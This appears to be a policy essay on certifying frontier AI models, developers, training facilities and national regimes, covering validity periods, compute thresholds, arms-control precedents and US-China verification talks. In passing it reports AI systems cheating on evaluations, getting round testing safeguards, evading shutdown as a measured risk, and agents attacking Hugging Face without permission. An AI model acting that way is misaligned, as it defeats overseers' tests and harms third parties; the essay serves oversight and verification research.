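| Developer D | The certified thing changes | D's staff start using a much more capable model a month after the auditor leaves |
| Facility F | The standard falls behind | D trains a model as dangerous as M with a ninth of the compute |
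| State A | The world around it changes | A's law exempts tests before release, and then the worst accidents happen in tests |

If D publishes M's weights, the main danger to M's certificate comes from the world around it instead.

### Seven weeks in the lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead since GPT-4's, at just over three months.

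Suppose M has the highest score on the day it receives its certificate. If M keeps its lead for the median time, a competing model will pass it seven weeks later. M's certificate will still be true, but hospitals in State B that want the best model will want the new leader, which may not have a certificate yet.

The Decoder reports that each new leading model now improves on the previous leader by less than in the GPT-4 era. This helps evaluators, who could focus on what has changed since the last version they examined in full.

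### How many teams of evaluators

Stanford HAI's yearly *AI Index Report 2026* counts 59 notable American models released in 2025. If one team needed six weeks to examine each model, examining them all would take 354 team-weeks. A certifier whose teams each work 48 weeks a year would need seven or eight teams.

The six weeks are an assumption, and the testing times that developers and governments have agreed on vary widely. In 2025 METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 one week before its release, according to a copy of METR's account on Longterm Wiki. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

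| Time with each model | Basis | Team-weeks for 59 models | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | METR's access to GPT-4.5 | 59 | 1–2 |
| 30 days | The executive order | 253 | 5–6 |
| 6 weeks | Assumption | 354 | 7–8 |
| 90 days | The draft order | 759 | 16 |

A 90-day review would last almost twice as long as the median model stays in the lead. But 30 days may be too short for some tests, however many people the certifier hires. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, a model must rebuild real programs from scratch and can work for weeks at a time (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The American order also covers only hacking. The White House finished designing the hacking tests by August, and developers can decline to take part (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). Tests for biological weapons and loss of control would need additional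 time.

The count of 59 is also uncertain. Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand, and Stanford HAI warns that it is not a census. The first edition of the same survey, with data up to 12 February, counted 50 American models, and Epoch AI added nine in the next ten weeks. Many of the 59 are probably too weak to need a certificate, which would reduce the work, but an international body would also have to examine China's 35 notable models. At six weeks each, the 94 American and Chinese models would keep about 12 teams busy.

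The work would also fall unevenly on the companies. OpenAI released 20 of the notable models in 2025, or one every two and a half weeks. If each review took 30 days, the certifier would usually be examining one or two OpenAI models at once, and its staff would be at the company almost continuously.

Nobody has worked on this scale. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine model evaluation reports dated 2025, a few of which cover more than one model. It lists only two for 2026, as of late September, although METR also began examining whole companies that year.

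Renewals add to the certifier's work. If each model stays on sale for a year and its certificate lasts six months, the certifier would have to examine every model twice, and the 30-day reviews would need 11 teams instead of five or six. With a two-month certificate, they would need 32 teams. A short validity period is therefore practical only if a renewal takes much less work than the first review.

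### How far AI advances while a certificate lasts

Certifiers could choose a validity period by asking how much AI will improve before the certificate expires. Let T be the length of the certificate and d the time in which some measure of ability doubles. The measure then grows over the life of the certificate by a factor of

2^(T/d).

METR's time horizon measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max compared the model with two trends, one in which the horizon doubles every seven months and a more recent one in which it doubles every four.

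| Length of certificate | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times |

On the faster trend, if the best model could do two-hour tasks at the start of a one-year certificate, the best model could do 16-hour tasks by the time the certificate expired. A certifier who would accept at most a doubling in task length before expiry could issue certificates for four months on the faster trend or seven months on the slower one.

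The factor of eight describes the best models available, and M's weights do not improve by themselves, so it affects M's certificate only indirectly, for example because criminals can combine M with newer tools. It affects D's certificate directly, because an auditor who approved D's security and internal controls in January judged them against the models D had then, and by December D's staff might be working with models eight times as capable by this measure. The same problem applies to A's regulator, which has to supervise whatever D builds next.

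METR has already issued an assessment of this kind with a time limit. Its November report concluded that further development along the existing trend would pose little risk, over the next six months, of producing AI systems that sped up AI research more than tenfold or that could survive on their own while evading shutdown. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which would grow to about 7 hours 40 minutes in six months if it doubled every four months. After allowing for measurement error and the possibility that OpenAI already had better models internally, METR put the worst case at 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged even a 20-hour horizon too short for either danger.

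A one-year assessment would have left much less room, because on the four-month trend the horizon would pass 20 hours in under 12 months even without METR's allowances. Certificates for D could follow METR's method and expire before even a pessimistic forecast leaves the safe range.

METR attached conditions to its assessment, and a certificate would need conditions too. The assessment held only if there was no sudden breakthrough and no unusually large increase in compute. It also relied on several assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified independently, such as that the company had not trained the model to hide its reasoning.

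### What the time horizon leaves out

The horizon does not directly measure most of what B's officials fear. METR measures it on software tasks, and the November report did not assess biological weapons, persuasion, misuse or whether the model's goals matched its developer's. A model could learn to give useful help with a virus without any change in its horizon. An old model could also become more dangerous because a criminal found a better way to question it, and its horizon would stay the same.

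The horizon is also based on a 50 per cent success rate. At 80 per cent reliability, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was only about 30 minutes. METR also says that AI agents usually do worse in messy real conditions than on its tasks, so the horizon may overstate what they can do in practice, though a safety certifier can accept an overestimate more easily than an underestimate.

The measurement itself is imprecise. METR's 95 per cent range for the same model ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating by the model.

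Not every measure doubles. Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at about 14 points a year. A certifier using this index could let certificates lapse after a fixed gain, such as seven points, which would take about six months. The pace can also change. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and that METR's horizon began growing 40 per cent faster that October. Validity periods calculated in 2023 would therefore have been too long, so d needs regular review.

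### Tests that wear out

Standards fall behind partly because models become too good for the tests. Epoch AI says models usually reach a benchmark's ceiling within one to three years, after which the benchmark no longer distinguishes strong models from stronger ones. This is one reason Epoch AI keeps adding benchmarks to its collection, including nine in June 2026 and another 13 by 8 July.

In its November report, METR estimated the longest time horizon its tasks could measure. It calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real model had achieved on each task, and got about ten hours. If horizons double every four months, they would grow from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's level to ten hours in less than eight months. Removing some faulty tasks raised the limit to more than 15 hours, which adds only two or three months. The tasks could therefore become too easy to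 measure new models before a two-year certificate that relied on them expired.

Tests also go out of date because developers see them. Scale AI, which makes training data and tests, worked with the American testing centre to build DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale executive said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the particular questions instead of the subject. Scale therefore keeps DualChem's questions secret.

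Test questions are harder to keep secret when the developer runs the model. If B's testers put their 500 virus questions to M on D's servers, D could keep a copy and train M's successor to do badly on them. To be safe, testers would need fresh questions at each renewal. Renewing every four months would take 1,500 questions a year, two and a half times as many as DualChem contains, and experts would have to write and check them all. Confidential computing, which can hide the questions from D, would let the testers use each set for longer.

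The limit of 75 correct answers could also become too strict. If anyone could download a model that answered 300 of the questions correctly, refusing to certify M for answering 90 correctly would protect few people. The certifier should then reconsider the limit, but it should not raise it automatically whenever a competitor releases a dangerous model.

### How better algorithms erode a compute threshold

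The physical facts in F's certificate stay true for a long time. After inspectors count the 40,000 chips, they can use cameras, seals and delivery records to check whether anyone adds or removes any. The claim that nobody did undeclared training above a compute threshold can also remain true, but it becomes less reassuring every year.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, falls about threefold each year, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. At that rate, if a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, a model of the same ability will need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. D could then train it at F without crossing a threshold of 10²⁶, and inspectors would be correct to find no violation.

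Estimates of this rate vary. The tenfold fall every two years that Ho and colleagues cite comes to 3.2 times a year, almost the same figure. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, but thought anything from five to fourteen months plausible. Over two years, the compute needed would fall about 28-fold at the fast end of that range and about 3-fold at the slow end.

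| Halving time | Yearly improvement | Compute needed after two years for what took 10²⁶ FLOP | Chips needed to do it in 58 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3 × 10²⁵ | About 12,000 |
| About 7½ months | 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | About 4,400 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | About 1,400 |

F needs all 40,000 of its chips to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days. Intelligence agencies could probably find a secret site with 12,000 chips, but Scher and colleagues are unsure about one with 1,000. Erosion therefore makes hidden facilities harder to find, as well as weakening the threshold. These estimates leave out post-training and longer reasoning, which can improve a model without much more pre-training, so erosion may be faster than estimated.

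The certifier could lower the threshold by a factor of three every year, but it would then have many more training runs to check. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, growing 3.3 times a year. If each performed as many operations a second as F's chips, together they could do about 2,700 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, or 24,000 runs of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Most of these chips do other work, so the true numbers are far smaller, but the ratio between the two would be similar.

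A better approach would be to review the threshold yearly and base it on what models trained just below it can do. If one of those models answered 200 of the 500 virus questions correctly, the threshold would be too high, however fast models were improving on average.

### How often auditors return

Existing schemes for companies use intervals of one to three years. Illinois will require an audit every year from 2028. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, normally lasts three years, with a smaller check at least once a year. For states the intervals are longer:

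- In shipping, the IMO audits each member state about once every seven years.
- For money laundering, the FATF planned its current round of evaluations, which began in 2024, to take about six years. The previous round took about ten.
- In aviation, ICAO used to audit states in fixed cycles. Since 2013 it has monitored them continuously, collecting information between visits and deciding whom to visit according to risk.

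Six years between examinations is too long for AI. If the IAIO had last examined A in December 2020, its auditors would have finished almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A's statutes might not have changed since, but its regulator's staff and powers would have been suited to a different industry. ICAO's approach is the best of the three to copy, because it lets auditors visit a state when its industry grows quickly or its regulator loses staff.

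Yearly audits can miss a failure even when the latest one is recent. The accounting firm KPMG approved Silicon Valley Bank's accounts on 24 February 2023, and regulators closed the bank 14 days later.

Frontier AI has a similar case. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR examined risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the risk that agents would operate without the company's permission. It published its findings on 19 May in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Less than eight weeks later, on 11 July, OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. METR had not certified any of the four companies, but if it had, even a six-month certificate would still have been valid.

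The report also took nine weeks to appear after the examination ended, longer than the median model stays in the lead. METR's *Featured Research* dates its review of one part of Anthropic's February risk report to 8 May, at least ten weeks after the end of the period it discussed. Anthropic published its next risk report in August. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), describes it as a set of 186-page documents, almost all of it new. If outsiders needed ten weeks for each report, D's certificate would always describe the company as it was some months earlier. The certifier should therefore date the certificate from the end of the examination, not from the day it signs.

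### Expiry dates and triggers

A certifier could re-examine what it has certified in response to events rather than on a fixed date. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, combines the two methods. Companies that sign must update their safety report on a model if they have reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute or the model is released more widely.

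Early versions of the developers' own frameworks used growth in compute to decide when to repeat tests. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as if they were extra chips. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set a goal of repeating tests after a sixfold increase, or after three months of further fine-tuning. Both companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

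If D's algorithms improve threefold a year and its training runs grow 3.3-fold a year, as fast as world computing capacity, its effective compute grows about tenfold a year. OpenAI's trigger would then require new tests about every three and a half months, and Google DeepMind's about every nine. Unlike a fixed date, such a trigger requires tests more often when D progresses faster and less often when it slows. But it depends on D's own estimate of how much its algorithms have improved, and D knows that a lower estimate means fewer tests.

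A more serious weakness of triggers is that somebody has to notice the event. OpenAI needed a week to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and the EU's AI Office learned of some incidents from the press. An expiry date works even if nobody has noticed the problem or somebody has hidden it. The certificates should therefore have an expiry date as well as triggers.

Some safety researchers propose going further and updating a developer's safety case continuously. D would link each claim in the argument to a measurement. For example, if the case relied on M's filter blocking 999 of every 1,000 virus questions, a program would test the filter daily and alert D and the certifier when the figure fell to 990. Whether the certificate remained valid would then depend on current evidence. This method suits claims about filters, access to weights and chip counts, but not the claim that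 M has no hidden loyalty to A, which nobody can reliably measure. D would also have to be unable to alter the readings.

Regular outside examinations would still have to cover what the measurements leave out. METR concluded from its spring exercise that "sufficiently frequent" independent assessment was among the most valuable steps open to developers and policymakers (quoted in Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*). METR's second round ran from August to October, about six months after the first. It now recommends that each assessment analyse the company's internal incidents, whether its agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. A certifier could use the last of these to decide whether the next visit should come sooner.

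For a developer, a six-month certificate with triggers for early review seems a reasonable compromise. On the faster trend, the developer's models would become 2.8 times as capable by METR's measure in that time, and with only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, examining each one twice a year is feasible. A model's certificate could also last six months if the developer left the model unchanged, since its successors would need their own certificates anyway. A training facility's certificate would need a yearly review of the threshold, while a national regime could be monitored continuously and fully audited every two or three years.

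For open weights, an expiry date matters less than a careful review before publication. Lee and Hedlin describe a framework from the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI that sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish a "green" model in full and must hold back a "red" one until reviewers have examined it. They can release a "yellow" model in stages, share it only with approved researchers, or keep it on their own servers while evaluators study its weights. If D treated M as yellow for six months, evaluators could see how attackers tried to misuse it while D could still switch it off.

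## Which kind of certificate rival states could accept

Rival governments can judge any proposed certificate by what they would have to reveal for their own companies to get it, and by how much it would reassure them if the other side had one. For example, a six-month certificate for Developer D in State A is useful to State B only if A admits examiners twice a year and B believes their findings.

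If B has developers of its own, each government faces both tests at once. When A demands to see the training records of B's developers, it must expect B to ask for D's. A will therefore want inspections to be gentle for D and thorough for B's companies.

| Certificate for | What A would reveal | What B could conclude | What B would still doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M, tested through D's public service | Nothing that a customer cannot see | M, as sold in B, passes B's questions | Hidden behaviour; other versions of M |
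| Model M, tested with its filter off on computers both sides have secured | A score, if the security holds | What a thief could do with M | Whether D has a more dangerous model |
| Developer D, in a full audit | Training methods, unreleased models, weak points in security | Whether D follows its own rules | Deception that A's government ordered |
| Facility F, by counting chips | How many chips D can use, and where | How much F could compute | What F did compute |
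| Facility F, by checking its computing too | The same, with a pass or fail for each declared job | Whether anyone trained a large secret model there | Small runs; sites elsewhere |
| State A | Statutes, staffing and some old files | A is able to control D | Whether A wants to |

### Putting numbers on reassurance

Suppose B's officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that A is letting D train a secret model more dangerous than M. A certificate should lower that figure only if A would have trouble getting it while cheating. If an honest A always gets the certificate, and a cheating A gets it with probability p, B should afterwards put the chance of cheating at

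0.2p / (0.2p + 0.8).

The values of p below are guesses, but they follow the strengths and weaknesses of each kind of inspection.

| Certificate | p | Chance of cheating afterwards | Could inspectors do it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of M | 100% | 20% | Yes |
| Review of A's laws and regulator | 90% | 18% | Yes, if A agreed |
| Moderate audit of D (AAL-2) | 80% | 17% | Nobody had by January 2026 |
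| Count of F's chips | 70% | 15% | Yes, if C agreed |
| High-assurance audit of D (AAL-3) | 30% | 7% | No |
| Checks on all of F's computing | 20% | 5% | No, they need new devices |

Testing a declared model does not reassure a rival state that fears secret training, because a secret model does not change the declared model's score. Such tests would come first if the rival were worried about the declared model itself. Inspectors' current methods would leave the rival almost as worried about secret training as before, and the methods that would help are either too intrusive or unfinished. Counting chips is the best available method because it exposes much less than an audit of the developer.

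No certificate brings the estimated chance that a rival is cheating to zero. A government that insists on certainty will reject all of them, even one that cuts its estimate from 20 per cent to 5. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter post that applies lessons from nuclear verification to AI, Panda (2026) argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking.

### Counting missiles at Votkinsk

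The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem at a missile factory. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, they gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, so the Americans feared that an SS-20 might leave the plant disguised as an SS-25.

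From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived at Votkinsk and watched the factory gate day and night. They counted the missiles that came out and measured vehicles big enough to carry one. A few times a year they could have a missile's canister opened and look inside. Later they also used an X-ray machine that showed just enough of the missile to tell the two types apart.

The American inspectors could not enter the assembly halls, so they did not see how Soviet engineers built the SS-25, how its guidance worked or what its warhead could do. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made motors for the Pershing II, a banned American missile.

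In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about the X-ray procedure, and Soviet officials moved some missiles out of the Votkinsk plant over the inspectors' objections. Washington knew immediately because American inspectors were at the gate. If Moscow had merely certified its own factory, the Americans might never have found out. The two governments settled the dispute, and the treaty's monitoring at Votkinsk ran for its full 13 years, until 2001.

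Inspectors at F could count chips in much the same way, without reading anyone's code. But gate checks that would catch a missile leaving on a lorry could miss M's weights, which a thief could carry out on a disk. The closest equivalent to the X-ray would be a device that reported only whether the chips' work matched the declared job, and nobody has finished building one. Inspecting F also could not reveal training at other sites, just as watching the gate at Votkinsk could not show whether the Soviets were assembling missiles elsewhere. The Americans therefore also relied on satellites and inspections at other sites.

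### What states can check from home

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to end nuclear testing, but they could not agree on inspections. Underground explosions were hard to distinguish from earthquakes without visiting the site. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviets offered two or three. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect for itself, but did not cover underground tests. An article in War on the Rocks, a US publication on defence, recommends this history to anyone designing verifiable limits on AI. It draws a similar distinction between watching data centres, which are large and visible, and requiring their operators to hand over logs.

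A publicly sold AI model is easy to check, because B's officials can buy access to M and question it without A's consent. D's unreleased models and whatever else runs at F would be harder to check. A model certificate could therefore be the easiest for rivals to agree on while leaving out the activities they fear most, as the 1963 treaty left out underground nuclear tests.

Rival states did eventually find a way to verify underground nuclear tests. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in Nevada and Kazakhstan to compare ways of estimating an explosion's size. The experiment certified nothing, but two years later the governments, having seen each other's instruments work, agreed on inspection rules for an older treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons.

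### Washington and Beijing in December 2026

American and Chinese officials are now discussing something closer to that experiment than to Votkinsk. Their AI talks grew out of a May summit in Beijing. At the White House in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", as the Trump administration calls AI, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement. It classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to reduce misunderstanding.

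On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would suit certification of models. If both governments used the same 500 virus questions, or at least knew how the other had written its questions, each could interpret the other's scores. But the exchange Bessent described covers methods rather than results, and neither government has promised to accept the other's test of a model or even to share its own.

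Some American specialists think this is the right level of ambition. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited sharing of information about new threats and of ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control, with unofficial experts handling the less sensitive subjects. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adds methods for keeping models inside safe environments, which would also help certify developers. The Brookings paper takes the idea of "parallel" work from Matt Sheehan of Carnegie.

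Trump has closed off the more ambitious options for now. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. In September he had told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). An international body that certified American law would be the clearest example of what he opposes, and he would be unlikely to welcome one with power over American developers either. His statements don't rule out American tests of models or an arrangement between two governments.

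Xi, by contrast, called in Shenzhen for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In July he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and earlier in the summer for more laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Most of these are tasks for governments, so his position fits certification of states best, with common standards for models as a second possibility. The ministry's account describes no agreed safety mechanism, and Xi could support common rules without letting foreigners check how China applies them.

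Beijing has also rejected a slowdown in AI development. That rules out a facility certificate meant to cap training, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but not one that only requires operators to declare their chips and large training runs. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept any agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might get China to negotiate, but it would be a poor basis for inspections that need the host's cooperation for years.

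The incident channel has most to do with developers and their regulators, because a government can pass on only what its companies tell it. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, notes that leading companies in both countries do not currently provide the information the channel would need. B could still use the channel to judge A's regime. If B learned from the press of an attack by D's agents, and A notified B three weeks later or never, B would learn something about A's regulator without inspecting it.

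The most specific result from Shenzhen falls outside all four kinds of certification. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No proposal for civilian certification would let inspectors into a command centre to check compliance. In the same interview, Bessent called American companies' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. An official with that view is unlikely to rely on a Chinese safety certificate soon.

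The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that rivalry over chips, talent and military uses makes any such talks vulnerable to worries about intent, access and verification.

### Unequal secrets

At Votkinsk and Magna, each side gave up roughly what it got. The same certificate for AI would cost the two countries different things.

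Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and Xi has promoted open models abroad. American evaluators can download these models and test them without safeguards, and they don't need to ask Beijing. The US testing centre did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025. The leading American models are mostly closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in China. If a certificate for models required tests without safeguards, American companies would have to reveal more than they do now, while many Chinese companies would not.

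Counting chips would shift the burden to China, because a Chinese register would show Washington how many chips China has, how many are Chinese-made and how some of the American ones arrived despite export controls. Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind". An inspector inside a Chinese data centre could check this, and Beijing may prefer to leave Bessent uncertain. Beijing would also worry that Washington might use the register to decide which buyers to cut off next.

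The two governments could exchange different kinds of concessions. In the hypothetical case, A could let B's testers question its closed models on secured computers, while B declared its chips and let A's inspectors count them. Each would open the area where it had more to hide and gain reassurance about the area where the other did. Negotiators would argue about whether the concessions were equal, but they would not have to pretend that identical inspections burden both sides equally. The deal would probably have to include a promise not to use inspection data for export controls.

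### The September call

Other governments have been more willing to ask for an international body. On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal on frontier AI. According to the Finnish president's press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined by then. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission.

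In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes their three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
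- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore an international institution to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

World leaders have called for global oversight of frontier AI. The companies' part in this concerns models and developers. The leaders did not say what the institution would verify, so it could inspect data centres, audit regulators or only help others do so. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed the call when it launched. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed it.

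The signatories had less to lose than those four countries. Few of them have a frontier developer, so most are like the hospitals in B, which want to know whether the models they buy are safe. Their support is evidence of demand for certificates, but it gives little evidence about whether a country with its own frontier developer would let inspectors in.

Germany, Canada, Australia and the rest could act on that demand without the American or Chinese government. If they agreed to buy only models that an outside body had tested, American and Chinese companies would have a reason to volunteer their models for testing. No foreign inspector would need to enter either country, because a company could bring its model to the testers. This would work for certifying models and, to some extent, developers, but not for training facilities or a national regime, over which a developer has no authority.

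Stubb seems aware that the UN's name could be an obstacle. According to Enikos' *AI*, a Greek news report, he told Politico that he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to leave the question open so that nobody rejected the idea for that reason alone. Stubb's call also does not ask for a slowdown, which removes one of Beijing's objections. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, favours a more national approach. He told the General Assembly that every region should be able to scrutinise the systems it uses, and that countries must build the capacity to audit models themselves. A government that did so could judge model M itself and would need an international certificate mainly for developer D's hidden models and training facility F's chips.

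### Claims that both sides could check

"AI must remain under human control" appears in both the September call and Chinese statements, but nobody could certify it as it stands. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, examines how to turn such goals into concrete claims that others can check. Its twelve authors include Wang Dong of Peking University, Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyber policy, and Jeffrey Ding, an American scholar of China's AI industry. The paper is meant to support dialogue between the two countries and to prepare for more capable systems.

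In D's case, political goals could become checkable claims like these.

| Goal | Claim that an examiner could check | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets help with a biological weapon | M answers no more than 75 of the 500 virus questions correctly | Model M |
| Humans stay in control | D's staff stopped every running copy of M within ten minutes in a surprise drill | Developer D |
| Neither side races in secret | F hosted no undeclared training run above 10²⁶ FLOP this year | Facility F |
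| Governments warn each other | A sent B a notice within three days of every serious incident in D's log | State A |

Each claim is much narrower than the goal. A model could pass and still help a criminal in some other way. But rival states can agree on how to check whether a developer stopped its model within ten minutes, even if they disagree about what human control means.

Shih and colleagues treat oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary ways to check claims. In the hypothetical case, oversight could mean examiners watching the drill and reading D's log. Proof could mean showing cryptographically that M's score came from the same weights that D sells in B. Infrastructure could mean chips, sensors or network taps at F that record how much computing took place.

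Proof best meets the first of a rival's tests because it reveals so little. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong writes that cryptography can already show an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Dong also wants third parties to run safety tests that others can replicate, and wants systems to keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo also favours checking a narrow set of claims while withholding weights, data and details of infrastructure. The post reports that leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government on 28 July to support tools for pacing AI development.

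Even a valid proof of how M was trained would not show what D did with its other chips. D could prove that 40,000 chips had trained M exactly as declared, and still use another 20,000 for something else. Only a count of all the chips could reveal the rest. D also could not prove that M has no hidden loyalty to A.

Both sides would also have to trust the tools. If only A's engineers designed the sensors at F, B would suspect a hidden flaw, and A would suspect one in B's sensors. Shih and colleagues therefore consider how to do verification research that both sides trust. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. Panda recommends doing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems politically unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts.

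The United States and China have tried such an exchange before. From the mid-1990s their weapons laboratories worked together on ways to guard and account for nuclear materials, and in 1998 they demonstrated equipment at an institute near Beijing. The programme collapsed after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing nuclear weapons secrets, even though the experts had shared methods for guarding material, not weapon designs. A spying scandal could end an AI exchange in the same way, so its organisers should keep its subject narrow and agree in advance on what each side may take home.

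### Can a rival trust the other's regulator?

Trager and colleagues propose certifying states, partly because this keeps foreign inspectors out of developers' offices. Some supporters go further, arguing that no other kind of certificate respects sovereignty, since only a developer's own government has the right to make it admit inspectors. Critics reply that a rival state will never trust a certificate that relies on that government's own regulator.

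Supporters of certifying national regimes can point to long experience. The United States and China both belong to ICAO and the FATF, and both let foreign assessors judge how well they enforce the rules. Both have accepted published assessments of their bank supervisors, although neither would let a rival search its banks. Their aviation regulators also rely on some of each other's findings, despite their governments' rivalry.

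The critics' evidence comes from cases where a state could have gained by cheating. The United States sent its own inspectors to Votkinsk instead of asking Moscow to certify the plant, and it knew what had happened there in March 1990 because of them. Aviation regulators can rely on one another because no government gains when its airliners crash, but a state might gain a great deal from a secret AI model. Even in aviation, China stopped trusting the FAA on the Boeing 737 MAX within a day of the second crash, though nobody had accused the United States of cheating.

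Sovereignty is a weaker argument for certifying national regimes than it looks. Certifying a country's regime keeps foreign inspectors out of its AI facilities, but it also means that foreigners judge its laws and officials. An American administration that rejects "globalist regulation" could find a foreign verdict on laws passed by Congress harder to accept than a foreign test of one company's product, particularly if the company volunteered. Inspecting a facility also doesn't violate sovereignty if the host agrees to it in a treaty. The Soviet Union was as protective of its sovereignty as any country, and it housed American inspectors beside a missile factory because it got the same right in Utah.

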